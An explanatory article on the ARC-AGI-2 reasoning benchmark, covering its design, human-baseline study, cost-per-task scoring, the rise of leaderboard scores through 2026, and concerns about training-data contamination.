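# ARC-AGI-2 and the 85% grand-prize target

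## The ARC puzzles and why a second version was made

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it on 24 March 2025 as a harder successor to a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that share an unstated rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people can do this without training, but the AI systems of early 2025 mostly could not. The Foundation also opened a contest with a $700,000 grand prize for the first team to score 85% with a program it would share openly. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams had passed that mark by December 2026.

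ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Its makers later added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's), to distinguish it from other tests called ARC. The 2019 set is now called ARC-AGI-1.

### What a task asks

A task begins with demonstration pairs, usually about three, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The task then gives a test input, or sometimes several, without the output. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, shown to people as colours and to programs as integers. The solver must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test input. ARC Prize allows two and counts the input as solved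 if either grid matches exactly (two-attempt scoring, or pass@2). Solvers get a second attempt because some demonstrations can be interpreted in two ways.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives several example tasks. In one, the solver has to pick out the most common of the shapes scattered over a grid. In another, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. In a third, a diagonal line rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. No words accompany the tasks. People wrote them by hand and gave each its own rule, because a developer who reverse-engineered a task-generating program could solve everything it produced.

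### Core knowledge and learning efficiency

The puzzles grew out of an argument about what intelligence is. AI researchers had usually compared machines with people by their skill at some task, such as chess. Chollet objected that a developer can produce skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is little evidence of how the system would cope with something nobody had prepared it for. A person has to learn chess using general abilities, so playing it well is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a chess program.

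Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how much the new situations differ from that experience. If two systems reach the same skill over the same range of tasks, the one that needed less experience and prior knowledge is more intelligent. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that within a single puzzle, the demonstration pairs are the experience and the rule is the skill. "Skill acquisition" here therefore means a few minutes of inference rather than months of training.

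A fair comparison on these terms requires people and machines to start from similar knowledge. Chollet therefore limited the puzzles to "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for concepts that children typically have before the age of four. These include the ideas that objects hold together, persist when covered, and affect each other by contact. They also include counting, comparing, adding and subtracting quantities below about ten, and the basic geometric concepts of symmetry, rotation, connection, and inside versus outside. Chollet added goal-directedness because people often read a pair of grids as the start and end of a purposeful action, though a solver may not strictly need this concept. The puzzles use no language, since English text would put people who cannot read it, and machines not trained on text, at a disadvantage.

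*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) analyzes Chollet's definition and warns that tying general intelligence to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. The objection has some force because Chollet's own requirements for a good benchmark include a statistical link, established by experiment, between success on the test and success on real-world tasks.

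### The Foundation and its definition of AGI

Chollet, who also created the deep-learning library Keras, held the first ARC contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Two more followed in 2022 and 2023 with Lab42, a Swiss AI nonprofit. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, with about $1.1 million in prizes, and paid for it themselves. The following January they turned the project into a foundation with Greg Kamradt, who had co-led the 2024 contest, as its president (ARC Prize, 2025).

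In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) gives its working definition of AGI, which is reached when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Its *ARC-AGI Series* page instead defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, which is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition. A system could meet the first definition but fail the second if it managed every task that anyone thought to try but used far more examples or computation than a person would.

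Defining AGI by a gap also means that no single test can show that a system is AGI. A system that solves one set of puzzles has closed only the part of the gap that those puzzles cover, and the Foundation can look for parts that remain.

### How scores on the old test rose

The winner of the 2020 contest, who competed as icecuber, scored 20% on the hidden tasks with brute-force program search. The solver builds many chains of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, and runs each chain on the demonstration inputs. If a chain reproduces all the demonstration outputs, the solver applies it to the test input. The number of chains grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three steps and a trillion of six, so the method misses rules that need many steps.

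Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, did worse. Among pure LLMs, which answer directly without an extended reasoning phase, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, in 2024, scored about 5%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Developers scaled up such models more than 10,000 times between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC score by any kind of system rose only to about a third.

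Test-time adaptation ended the stall. It includes any method that adjusts the solver to each new task during the test, by search or by further training. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, used training. For each task, they trained an eight-billion-parameter language model a little more on altered copies of the task's demonstration pairs, then had it predict the output. They scored 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% with a similar approach but was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code closed.

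On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented results for a preview of o3, a reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times the computation. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

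*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of those two runs at $200 and $20,000 a task. These figures are uncertain because OpenAI had set no price for the preview. ARC Prize had to use another model's price, and the choice made a large difference. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public tasks. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for the same run. For the hidden tasks, ARC Prize has since switched to a rate of $80 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), which gives $26 a task for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the more expensive one. Paying a person cost roughly $5 a task, so the 87.5% result was far more expensive than human work on any of these estimates.

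OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computation. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, as ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). By November 2026, the leading commercial models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

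### Five faults in ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues began work on a replacement in late 2021, three years before the o3 result, for reasons that did not depend on any one AI system.

The 2020 contest had already shown that the original test was vulnerable to brute force. The best entry scored 20%, but when the organisers pooled all the entries, 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one team, and the successful teams had used variations of brute-force search. No single program scored 49%, so the figure is best read as the share of tasks such methods could solve. A search program by Agnis Liukis later reached 40%, and by the end of 2024 a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could score 81%. Chollet and colleagues also estimated that a language model could reach 85% on the original test by writing, running and debugging about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions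 of dollars. A score alone does not show how efficient a solution is, so ARC Prize now publishes the cost per task (the money spent on a run divided by the number of tasks) beside each score.

The original version also lacked a consistent measure of human performance. Two people had tried the hidden tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and outside researchers had tested paid online workers on the public ones, but the makers had not tested a broad group of people under consistent conditions. "Human level" could therefore mean several things. For 99% of the public tasks, at least one of the ten online workers who tried the task solved it, yet the average human score that ARC Prize lists for the public tasks is 64.2%. The o3 preview scored well above that average and well below the two original testers.

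Those two testers' results also suggest that ARC-AGI-1 could barely distinguish between strong solvers, because able people could solve more than 97% of it without much effort.

Solvers also tended to do better on the public evaluation tasks than on the hidden ones. The ARChitects, for example, scored 72.5% on a sample of 100 public tasks but 53.5% on the private set. The public tasks may have been easier, or developers may have tuned their systems to tasks they could see. In 2024 ARC Prize treated a gap of more than ten points between public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system was fitted to particular examples at the expense of the general skill. But without comparable human results on both sets, nobody could separate the two causes with confidence.

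The last fault was that information about the private tasks slowly leaked. All four contests from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and organisers showed entrants their scores during the contest. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores. One score reveals very little, but a team that changes one part of its program and sees the score rise has learned something about the hidden tasks. Over thousands of submissions, entrants' programs can become tuned to the quirks of those 100 tasks.

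### What changed, and the three evaluation sets

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format and the restriction to core knowledge. For the evaluation set, the makers removed every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved, wrote new ones that often combine several rules, and tested the candidate tasks on more than 400 people. They divided the evaluation tasks into three sets of 120, matched for human difficulty. They also published 1,000 training tasks, which vary widely in difficulty and do not count towards a score.

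| Set | Who has access to the tasks | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private | Selected outside services, such as companies whose models ARC Prize tests over the internet | Open leaderboard, and provisional scores during a contest |
| Private | No outside party | Final contest scores |

The division addresses the leakage problem. While a contest is running, entrants see only their semi-private scores, and ARC Prize reports the private result once, after the contest has closed. The semi-private tasks are less secure because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that this carries some risk of leakage. The open leaderboard, which ranks commercial and other systems and carries no prize, uses the semi-private set. A commercial model's score on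 it and a contest winner's final score therefore come from different tasks, even when both are labeled ARC-AGI-2.

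## How the new tasks were written and tested on people

Chollet and colleagues tested the candidate tasks on members of the public and used the results to decide which ones to keep. They needed the three evaluation sets to be equally hard so that scores could be compared across them. They also needed evidence that people find the tasks easy, which ARC-AGI-1 largely lacked.

### From candidates to matched sets

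Foundation staff and partners wrote new tasks and added unused ones from earlier versions. They prepared more than they needed because they expected to discard many, and testing a few extra on people costs little. They removed every task from the evaluation sets that an entry had solved in the 2020 contest. In all, Chollet and colleagues tested 1,417 tasks on people.

A candidate task was kept if at least two people, working independently, solved it within two attempts. About a third of the candidates had more than one test input, and at this stage these could pass if two people each solved just one input. In a later, stricter check, two independent testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets.

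The makers then compared the surviving tasks. If they judged that one program would probably solve two of them, they reviewed the pair and removed the overlap so that a solver could not earn credit twice for one idea.

Finally, the makers calculated the share of testers who got each task fully right and balanced the sets so that mean human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. New tasks went preferentially to the hidden sets, and tasks that were already public stayed public. Tasks that most people found easy went into the training set, which the makers did not balance and only partly tested.

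The true difference between the sets may be more than one point, because with about ten people per task and 120 tasks per set, chance alone could hide a difference of about two points. Sets that are equally hard for people also may not be equally hard for a program, especially one trained on the older public tasks.

### Four kinds of difficulty

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks involved only a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". For ARC-AGI-2, the makers wanted tasks that combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. They illustrate four ways of doing this with published tasks, each identified by a code.

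In task e3721c99, the solver has to work out from the grid what the symbols mean. The input contains coloured rectangles with holes in them and other shapes that also have holes. The solver must give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If a red rectangle has two holes, for instance, every shape with two holes becomes red.

A person has to work out from the demonstrations that the rectangles are a key. They first have to notice that the shapes change colour, then find that the new colour depends on the number of holes in a shape, not on its size, position or outline. They can then see that each rectangle pairs a number of holes with a colour, like an entry in a map legend. To finish the task, they count the holes in each shape and paint it the matching colour.

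ARC Prize found that the reasoning systems of early 2025 checked this task for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and even recognised which elements were connected, but did not treat the rectangles as symbols. This is an informal observation, without counts of how often each error occurred.

In task 898e7135, several rules interact. The solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects, and place each one in the hole of matching shape inside the frame. An object fits its hole only after rescaling, so the solver cannot work out the rules separately and then combine the results. ARC Prize found that AI systems could consistently discover and apply one or very few global rules, but struggled when several rules applied at once.

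In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one ended up. It is practically impossible to predict where a later object goes without first placing the earlier ones, so a mistake near the start carries through to the end.

In task b5ca7ac4, the rule changes with context. The solver stacks the shapes at the sides of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes left or right. A system might stack the shapes but still fail because it doesn't account for outline colour. ARC Prize reported that systems tended to focus on surface patterns in tasks of this type.

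### The human study

The makers tested people in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. Up to 34 participants at a time sat at computers in a conference room and worked alone for 90 minutes. They filled in a short survey, completed a tutorial on the interface, and worked through randomly assigned tasks. Each person received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for every task solved.

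In total, 407 people took part in 515 individual sessions. They made 13,405 attempts, about 33 per person, at 1,848 test inputs, many from tasks that the makers later dropped. Of these attempts, 8,277 (62%) succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

Chollet and colleagues report that people took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a task. In *ARC-AGI-3*, its paper on the next test in the series, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) puts the time at about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. By either figure, the new puzzles take some thought but can be solved in one sitting.

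Faster participants also tended to be more accurate. None of the background factors participants reported, including occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles, had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. The makers conclude that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. This evidence is fairly weak because self-ratings are noisy. A correlation with an established reasoning test would have been more convincing.

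### What each human percentage measures

Five human accuracy figures come out of this work. They differ in what they count and over which tasks.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | Share of evaluation tasks that at least two testers solved within two attempts |
| 75% | Share of people who solved a test input after attempting it, averaged over the test inputs in the final dataset |
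| 66% | Share of attempted tasks that the average participant solved; also published as average human performance on the public evaluation tasks |
| 62% | Share of all attempts at test inputs that succeeded, including those on discarded tasks |
| 60% | Average for the human panel on the semi-private set, as published at launch |

The 100% human score is that of the panel as a whole, not of any individual. A different handful of people tried each task, and the makers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved, so the score had to be 100%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had reached 100%, but the testers were members of the public, and no fixed group of ten worked through the whole test. Pooling results raises machine scores too, as it did for the 2020 contest entries.

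The gap between 75% and 66% has several likely causes. One is that a task can have more than one test input, and ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the guide published with the dataset, counts a task as solved only if the answer to every test input is right. The 120 public evaluation tasks have 172 test inputs, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). If people solved each input 75% of the time, independently of the others, they would fully solve about 67% of the tasks. But someone who has found a task's rule will usually solve all of its inputs, so this can explain only part of the gap. The 75% may also include some of the easier training tasks.

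The 60% and the 66% are harder to reconcile. The 60% is for the semi-private set and the 66%, from the dataset guide, is for the public set, yet the makers matched those sets to within a percentage point. They must have calculated the two averages differently or from different data. Either figure is a better comparison for a single AI system than 100%, though neither is exact. The contest gives partial credit when a system solves only some of a task's test inputs, while the 66% counts whole tasks.

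At launch, ARC Prize listed the 60% beside the 64.2% average for ARC-AGI-1 and said that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans". The older figure comes from a different kind of study. *H-ARC* (2024), the earlier test of online workers, scored only the first test input of each task. The averages also don't show that people need more time for the new tasks.

### How much the two-person rule proves

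A simple calculation shows how strict the selection rule is. Suppose ten people try a task and each has the same independent chance, p, of solving it. The task fails if nobody solves it or only one person does, so its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9.

With ten testers per task and at least two required to solve it, a task that half of people can solve passes about 99% of the time. A task that 30% can solve passes about 85% of the time, and one that only 10% can solve passes about 26% of the time. The rule keeps nearly all the tasks that are easy for people, but it also admits some that most people would fail. A 10% task that passes has a measured solve rate of at least 20%, which is at least double its true rate.

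Chollet and colleagues say that about nine or ten people attempted each task on average, but some tasks had fewer testers, which makes the rule stricter for those tasks. With seven testers, a task that 10% of people can solve would pass only about 15% of the time. The number of such tasks in the evaluation sets depends on how many hard candidates the makers wrote.

Critics of the human baseline estimate from the makers' chart of solves per task that more than 300 candidate tasks failed the two-person test. This suggests that the task writers could not reliably predict which tasks people would solve. The critics also estimate that an average of 4.8 out of nine or ten testers solved each semi-private task. That is roughly 50%, lower than any average the makers have published. If the critics are right, an AI system can outperform the typical tester while still scoring far below the 100% listed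 for humans.

A low solve rate might also mean that a puzzle has several reasonable answers. If it has two, the solver can use the second attempt to try the other one. Puzzles with more than two are probably uncommon, because contest programs have since scored above 85%, and they would have failed many tasks if they often had to guess which answer the makers intended.

The payment scheme may have caused the study to underestimate people's ability. Participants had 90 minutes and were paid $5 per solved task, so they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle than by persisting with it. Any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so a quick look followed by a skip lowered the average. In the later ARC-AGI-3 study, which used similar payments, a small group of participants raced through the tasks and often abandoned the harder ones, and the Foundation excluded their sessions. Skipping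 may have been less common in the ARC-AGI-2 study, where most people took the tasks in order. People with more time and no incentive to hurry would probably have scored above 60%, but the study cannot show by how much.

The panel figure can be much higher than the average, as another benchmark shows. *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 analogy tasks, reports that 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two participants when the marking allowed for typing errors. Average accuracy was 69%. The set includes the eight tasks that fewer than two participants solved. Dropping them, as ARC Prize does with such tasks, would have raised the panel figure to 100% but the average only to around 70%.

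Chollet and colleagues say that the study establishes that people with no prior training can solve every task, not that most people can. Two independent successes on a task are good evidence for this claim. There are 10^100 ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours, so a correct answer almost certainly means that the person understood the rule. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and two solvers among about ten of them are stronger evidence than two among thousands of specialists would be.

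ARC Prize kept the rule for its next test. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* again describes the test as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people, out of around ten, completed each environment (a small game with unstated rules). But for scoring efficiency, ARC Prize replaced the second-best human result with the median, because luck had too much influence on the old baseline. The same reasoning applies to ARC-AGI-2. Two successes out of ten show that a task is possible, but a claim about typical people needs an average or a median.

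### Resistance to brute-force search

The makers' main evidence that the new tasks are hard to solve by brute-force search is the score of icecuber's program, which won the 2020 contest. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 17% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set and 1.6%, or about two tasks out of 120, on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set.

Part of that fall is a direct result of the selection, because the makers had removed every task that this program solved in 2020. The newly written tasks are a fairer test, but they are still hard for the program. A puzzle with several interacting rules usually needs a longer chain of operations, which soon puts it out of reach of this kind of search.

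A more recent program, AlexNot, does much better without any neural network. Case and Danger presented it in 2026 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot searches for short programs that account for a task's demonstration pairs, using an evolutionary method that repeatedly varies the more promising programs. Built-in detectors for core-knowledge patterns guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

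For comparison, ARC Prize lists the top three private-set scores in the 2025 contest as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. Developers can study the public tasks while building a solver, so AlexNot's score on them may somewhat overstate its ability. But when Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks.

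AlexNot does not try combinations blindly, so its result is compatible with the claim that ARC-AGI-2 resists brute force. But the result counts against the stronger claim that search over explicit programs is hopeless without enormous computing power, because a search with suitable built-in knowledge can solve more than one in eight public tasks using very little computing power. ARC Prize accepts that brute force would eventually solve any ARC task given unlimited resources, so the benchmark's resistance to it depends on the resources available.

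### Reasoning or perception?

ARC-AGI-2 tasks generally have larger grids and more objects than the old ones, which suggests another explanation for low AI scores. A language model usually receives a grid as a sequence of numbers, so it has to work out which cells are adjacent, including those in different rows, before it can reason about objects. People see this at a glance. If larger grids make that step less reliable, low scores partly reflect poor perception.

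In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues provide evidence that perception matters in these puzzles. They treated each ARC-AGI-1 task as turning one image into another, and trained a small vision model on ARC data alone, with further training on each new task. A basic version scored 26.8%. Adding features suited to images, such as a two-dimensional representation of position and training on shifted and resized grids, raised the score to 54.5%. The model had only 18 million parameters (adjustable values), far fewer than a large language model has. A combination of several models scored 60.4%, close to the human average on that test.

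Hu and colleagues ran this comparison on the older puzzles, so it does not show how much of the extra difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 is perceptual. On e3721c99, the makers observed that the systems recognised connected elements but still missed what the rectangles meant, which suggests that perception was not the only problem there. In one game from *ARC-AGI-3*, which uses grids of 64 by 64 cells, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that supplied a hand-built strategy. The Foundation concluded that reading the grid was not holding such models back. But Opus 4.6 is a 2026 model, and the systems that scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025 may have been worse at reading grids.

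## Scores and cost on the open leaderboard, from launch to 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best AI score was about 4%. By November 2026 it was 95.8%. Both scores are for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models and some systems that outside developers have built on them.

### How ARC Prize runs and scores a test

Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model receives a task and returns its answer grids without running code or searching the web. ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which control how much computation it uses before answering, but runs each test only once. If a model fails to finish, the remaining tasks count as wrong.

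Models get two attempts at each test input, as human testers did. ARC Prize says the second attempt allows for mistakes in the data and for ambiguity, whether accidental or by design.

For tasks with several test inputs, the leaderboard seems to give partial credit, as the contest does. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, which is 112.5 of the 120 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9%, which is 100 and two-thirds. Marking each task simply right or wrong would produce only whole numbers of tasks. The scores fit a rule that splits one point per task equally among its test inputs. A model's score can therefore be slightly higher than the share of tasks it fully solved.

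### The launch scores and the 5% noise floor

The table combines the scores ARC Prize published at launch with those Chollet and colleagues give for 14 May 2025. eWeek reported the launch figures for Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Asterisks mark estimates.

| System | Score, March 2025 | Cost per task, March 2025 | Score, May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human panel, at least two people per task | 100% | $17 | – |
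| Human panel, average | 60% | $17 | – |
| o3 preview, low setting | 4%* | $200* | – |
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 3% | $0.25 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 | – |
| o1-pro | 1%* | $200* | 0.9% (low setting) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.3% | $0.08 | – |
| o3-mini, high setting | 0.0% | $0.41 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.0% | $0.29 | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.0% | $0.12 | 0.9% (8K setting) |
| o3, medium setting | – | – | 3.0% |

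ARC Prize had not run the o3 preview on the new test. It estimated the 4% score from tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1, and thought the high-compute setting might reach 15–20% at thousands of dollars per task. That projection is doubtful because the test's makers designed the new tasks to be harder for reasoning systems than the carried-over ones. The o1-pro figures came from partial results. The launch table listed o1-pro at about 50% on ARC-AGI-1, but the May table lists it at 23.3% on its low setting.

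Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because in their experience scores carry a consistent signal only above that level. Five percent is six tasks, and a system can get a few right through crude rules of thumb or patterns that happen to fit.

The results for o3-mini support this caution. Its ARC-AGI-1 score barely changed between March and May (35% and 34.5%), but its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from zero to 3.0%, a difference of three or four tasks. With sampling error alone, a system with a 3% chance of solving each task would score between about 1% and 6% on most sets of 120 similar tasks. The launch scores are therefore too imprecise to rank the o3 preview, the ARChitects' program and Gemini 2.0 Flash against each other, but they do show that all these systems were far below people.

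### Why each score comes with a cost

Since the launch, ARC Prize has reported costs with its scores because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. On this view, solving the puzzles by exhaustive search would not be intelligent, however high the score. A system that works out a rule can get the same score as one that tries millions of candidates, but the cost gives some indication of which method a system used.

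ARC Prize also limits its spending on a single semi-private run to $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 tasks. At $200 a task, the o3 preview would have cost $24,000.

Dividing the cost per task by the score gives the cost per solved task. On the launch figures, this is $5,000 for the o3 preview ($200 / 0.04) and about $8 for the ARChitects ($0.25 / 0.03). Their scores were too low to separate them, but the o3 preview spent roughly 600 times as much for each correct answer.

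Cost per solved task is unreliable when scores are low. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about 31 cents per solved task, which makes it look far more efficient than the ARChitects' program, but it had solved only one or two tasks. Multiplying the ARChitects' $8 by 120 also doesn't give the price of a perfect score, because a weak system probably solves the tasks that are easiest for it and may never solve the rest at any price.

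The cost per task also leaves out training. ARC Prize does not limit what a developer spends on training a model before the test, so a company can lower its reported cost by moving work from the test into training. The cost of computation at test time also does not measure experience or prior knowledge, which both matter in Chollet's definition of intelligence. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also counts the actions a solver takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the action count measures how much experience of an environment the solver needed, whereas cost measures only computing resources.

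Another objection is that prices change for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A company can cut its price without changing the model, and newer hardware makes the same computation cheaper. Cost estimates also depend on the assumed price. ARC Prize later repriced the o3 preview from $200 to $26 a task, which alone would reduce its cost per solved task on ARC-AGI-2 from $5,000 to $650.

ARC Prize started by measuring cost because it is the most direct way to compare people with AI. Counts of tokens or computer operations have no obvious human equivalent. ARC Prize uses public retail prices, which anyone can check, rather than a company's internal costs. These prices work reasonably well for comparing systems tested around the same time. Over a year or more, a fall in cost reflects cheaper hardware and commercial discounts as well as better methods.

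### Where the $17 comes from

ARC Prize reports a human cost of $17 a task, based on the attendance fees and rewards it paid participants. It set the fee with attendance in mind, and only 70% of the people who registered turned up. ARC Prize believes people could do the work for $2 to $5 a task, but it reports the higher figure because that reflects the data it collected.

The launch post doesn't show how the human cost per task was calculated, but the study's totals allow a rough check. People attempted an average of 26 test inputs per session, or around 19 tasks at an average of about 1.35 test inputs each. If they solved two-thirds of those tasks, the fee of $115 to $150 and the $5 rewards come to about $9 to $11 per task attempted and $14 to $17 per task solved. The published human figure is therefore closer to a cost per task solved, while the AI figures beside it are costs per task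 attempted. Measured per task attempted, people were probably cheaper than the table suggests.

The human cost figure also depends on what the participant's fee is taken to cover. When discussing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize later noted that most of the fee pays for time and willingness to take part. It priced the brain's energy use at 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, an ARC-AGI-2 task, which takes 2.7 minutes on average, would cost about a fiftieth of a cent. That figure can't be fairly compared with a model's retail price, which has to cover much more than electricity. Claims that AI has become cheaper than people on these puzzles therefore compare wages with retail prices, and they are little evidence of which uses resources more efficiently.

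### The rise to 95.8%

Scores rose slowly at first and then very quickly. The table gives notable results on the semi-private set.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
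| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra-high setting | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

In early December 2025, ARC Prize named Opus 4.5 the top commercial model and a system by the startup Poetiq the top "refinement" system. Refinement systems call an existing model repeatedly to try to improve its answers. Poetiq's system scored about 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 but cost nearly 14 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month, came within about a point of Poetiq's score without a refinement system, at about a sixteenth of the cost.

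GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both cost roughly $1.90 per task, but the score at that price rose from 52.9% to 85.0% within about four months. Pricing decisions may have played a part, but a 32-point increase is far too large to be noise. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that GPT-5.2 was already cheaper than people, since human participants received $5 for each solved task on top of their fee. GPT-5.5 cost less than even the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize considers the practical limit for people.

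GPT-5.5 scored exactly 85%, or 102 of 120 tasks. The first higher score in ARC Prize's list of results is Claude Fable 5's 89.2%, dated 9 June 2026. The list starts with Fable 5, so another model may have passed 85% in the preceding weeks. None of these results qualified for the contest's grand prize, which required openly shared programs that ran without internet access.

ARC Prize's list omits costs for the scores above 85%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes that model's cost per task as negligible, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls Opus 5 slightly more expensive than earlier leaders.

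The best score as of early December 2026 is GPT-6.2's 95.8%, equivalent to 115 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 93.8%. Only two and a half tasks separate these three, and each score comes from one run, so their order means little. The test is still useful for comparing weaker models. Of two models from October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2, while Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5%.

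Some of the most striking claims about ARC-AGI-2 are based on the public set and do not belong in this sequence. IntuitionLabs lists a 95.1% from the AI company Imbue among other systems' results, but it is a public-set score. The 75% that Poetiq announced with GPT-5.2 was also a public-set score, and The Decoder reported it before ARC Prize had tested that combination on hidden tasks. Developers can look at the public tasks and their answers while building a system, and they usually report the scores themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats all public-set results as self-reported. Before ARC Prize verifies an outside system, it expects the public and semi-private scores to be within three percentage points of each other.

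### Evidence that models had trained on ARC-like data

ARC Prize has found evidence that commercial models had already learned from ARC material. One model used the correct ARC colour coding in its reasoning without being told it. Models receive only numbers, and the colour people see for each number, such as green for 3, is an arbitrary convention. A model that consistently gets these pairings right was almost certainly trained on ARC puzzles or discussions of them.

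This is unsurprising, because the public tasks have been online for years, along with many programs and papers about them. It does not show that the model had seen the semi-private tasks. Knowing the colour code doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle, and the makers tried to give every task its own rule. But it does weaken the idea that this kind of puzzle is new to a model. A company might have trained its model on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not, and part of the score would then reflect that practice. Without knowing how much practice a model has had, nobody can work out how efficiently it learned, which is what Chollet originally wanted to measure.

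A separate risk is that the semi-private tasks could leak. To limit this, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, and it compares public with semi-private scores over time. Models are more likely to have trained on the public tasks, so they should score somewhat higher on them. If that advantage shrinks, the semi-private tasks may be leaking too.

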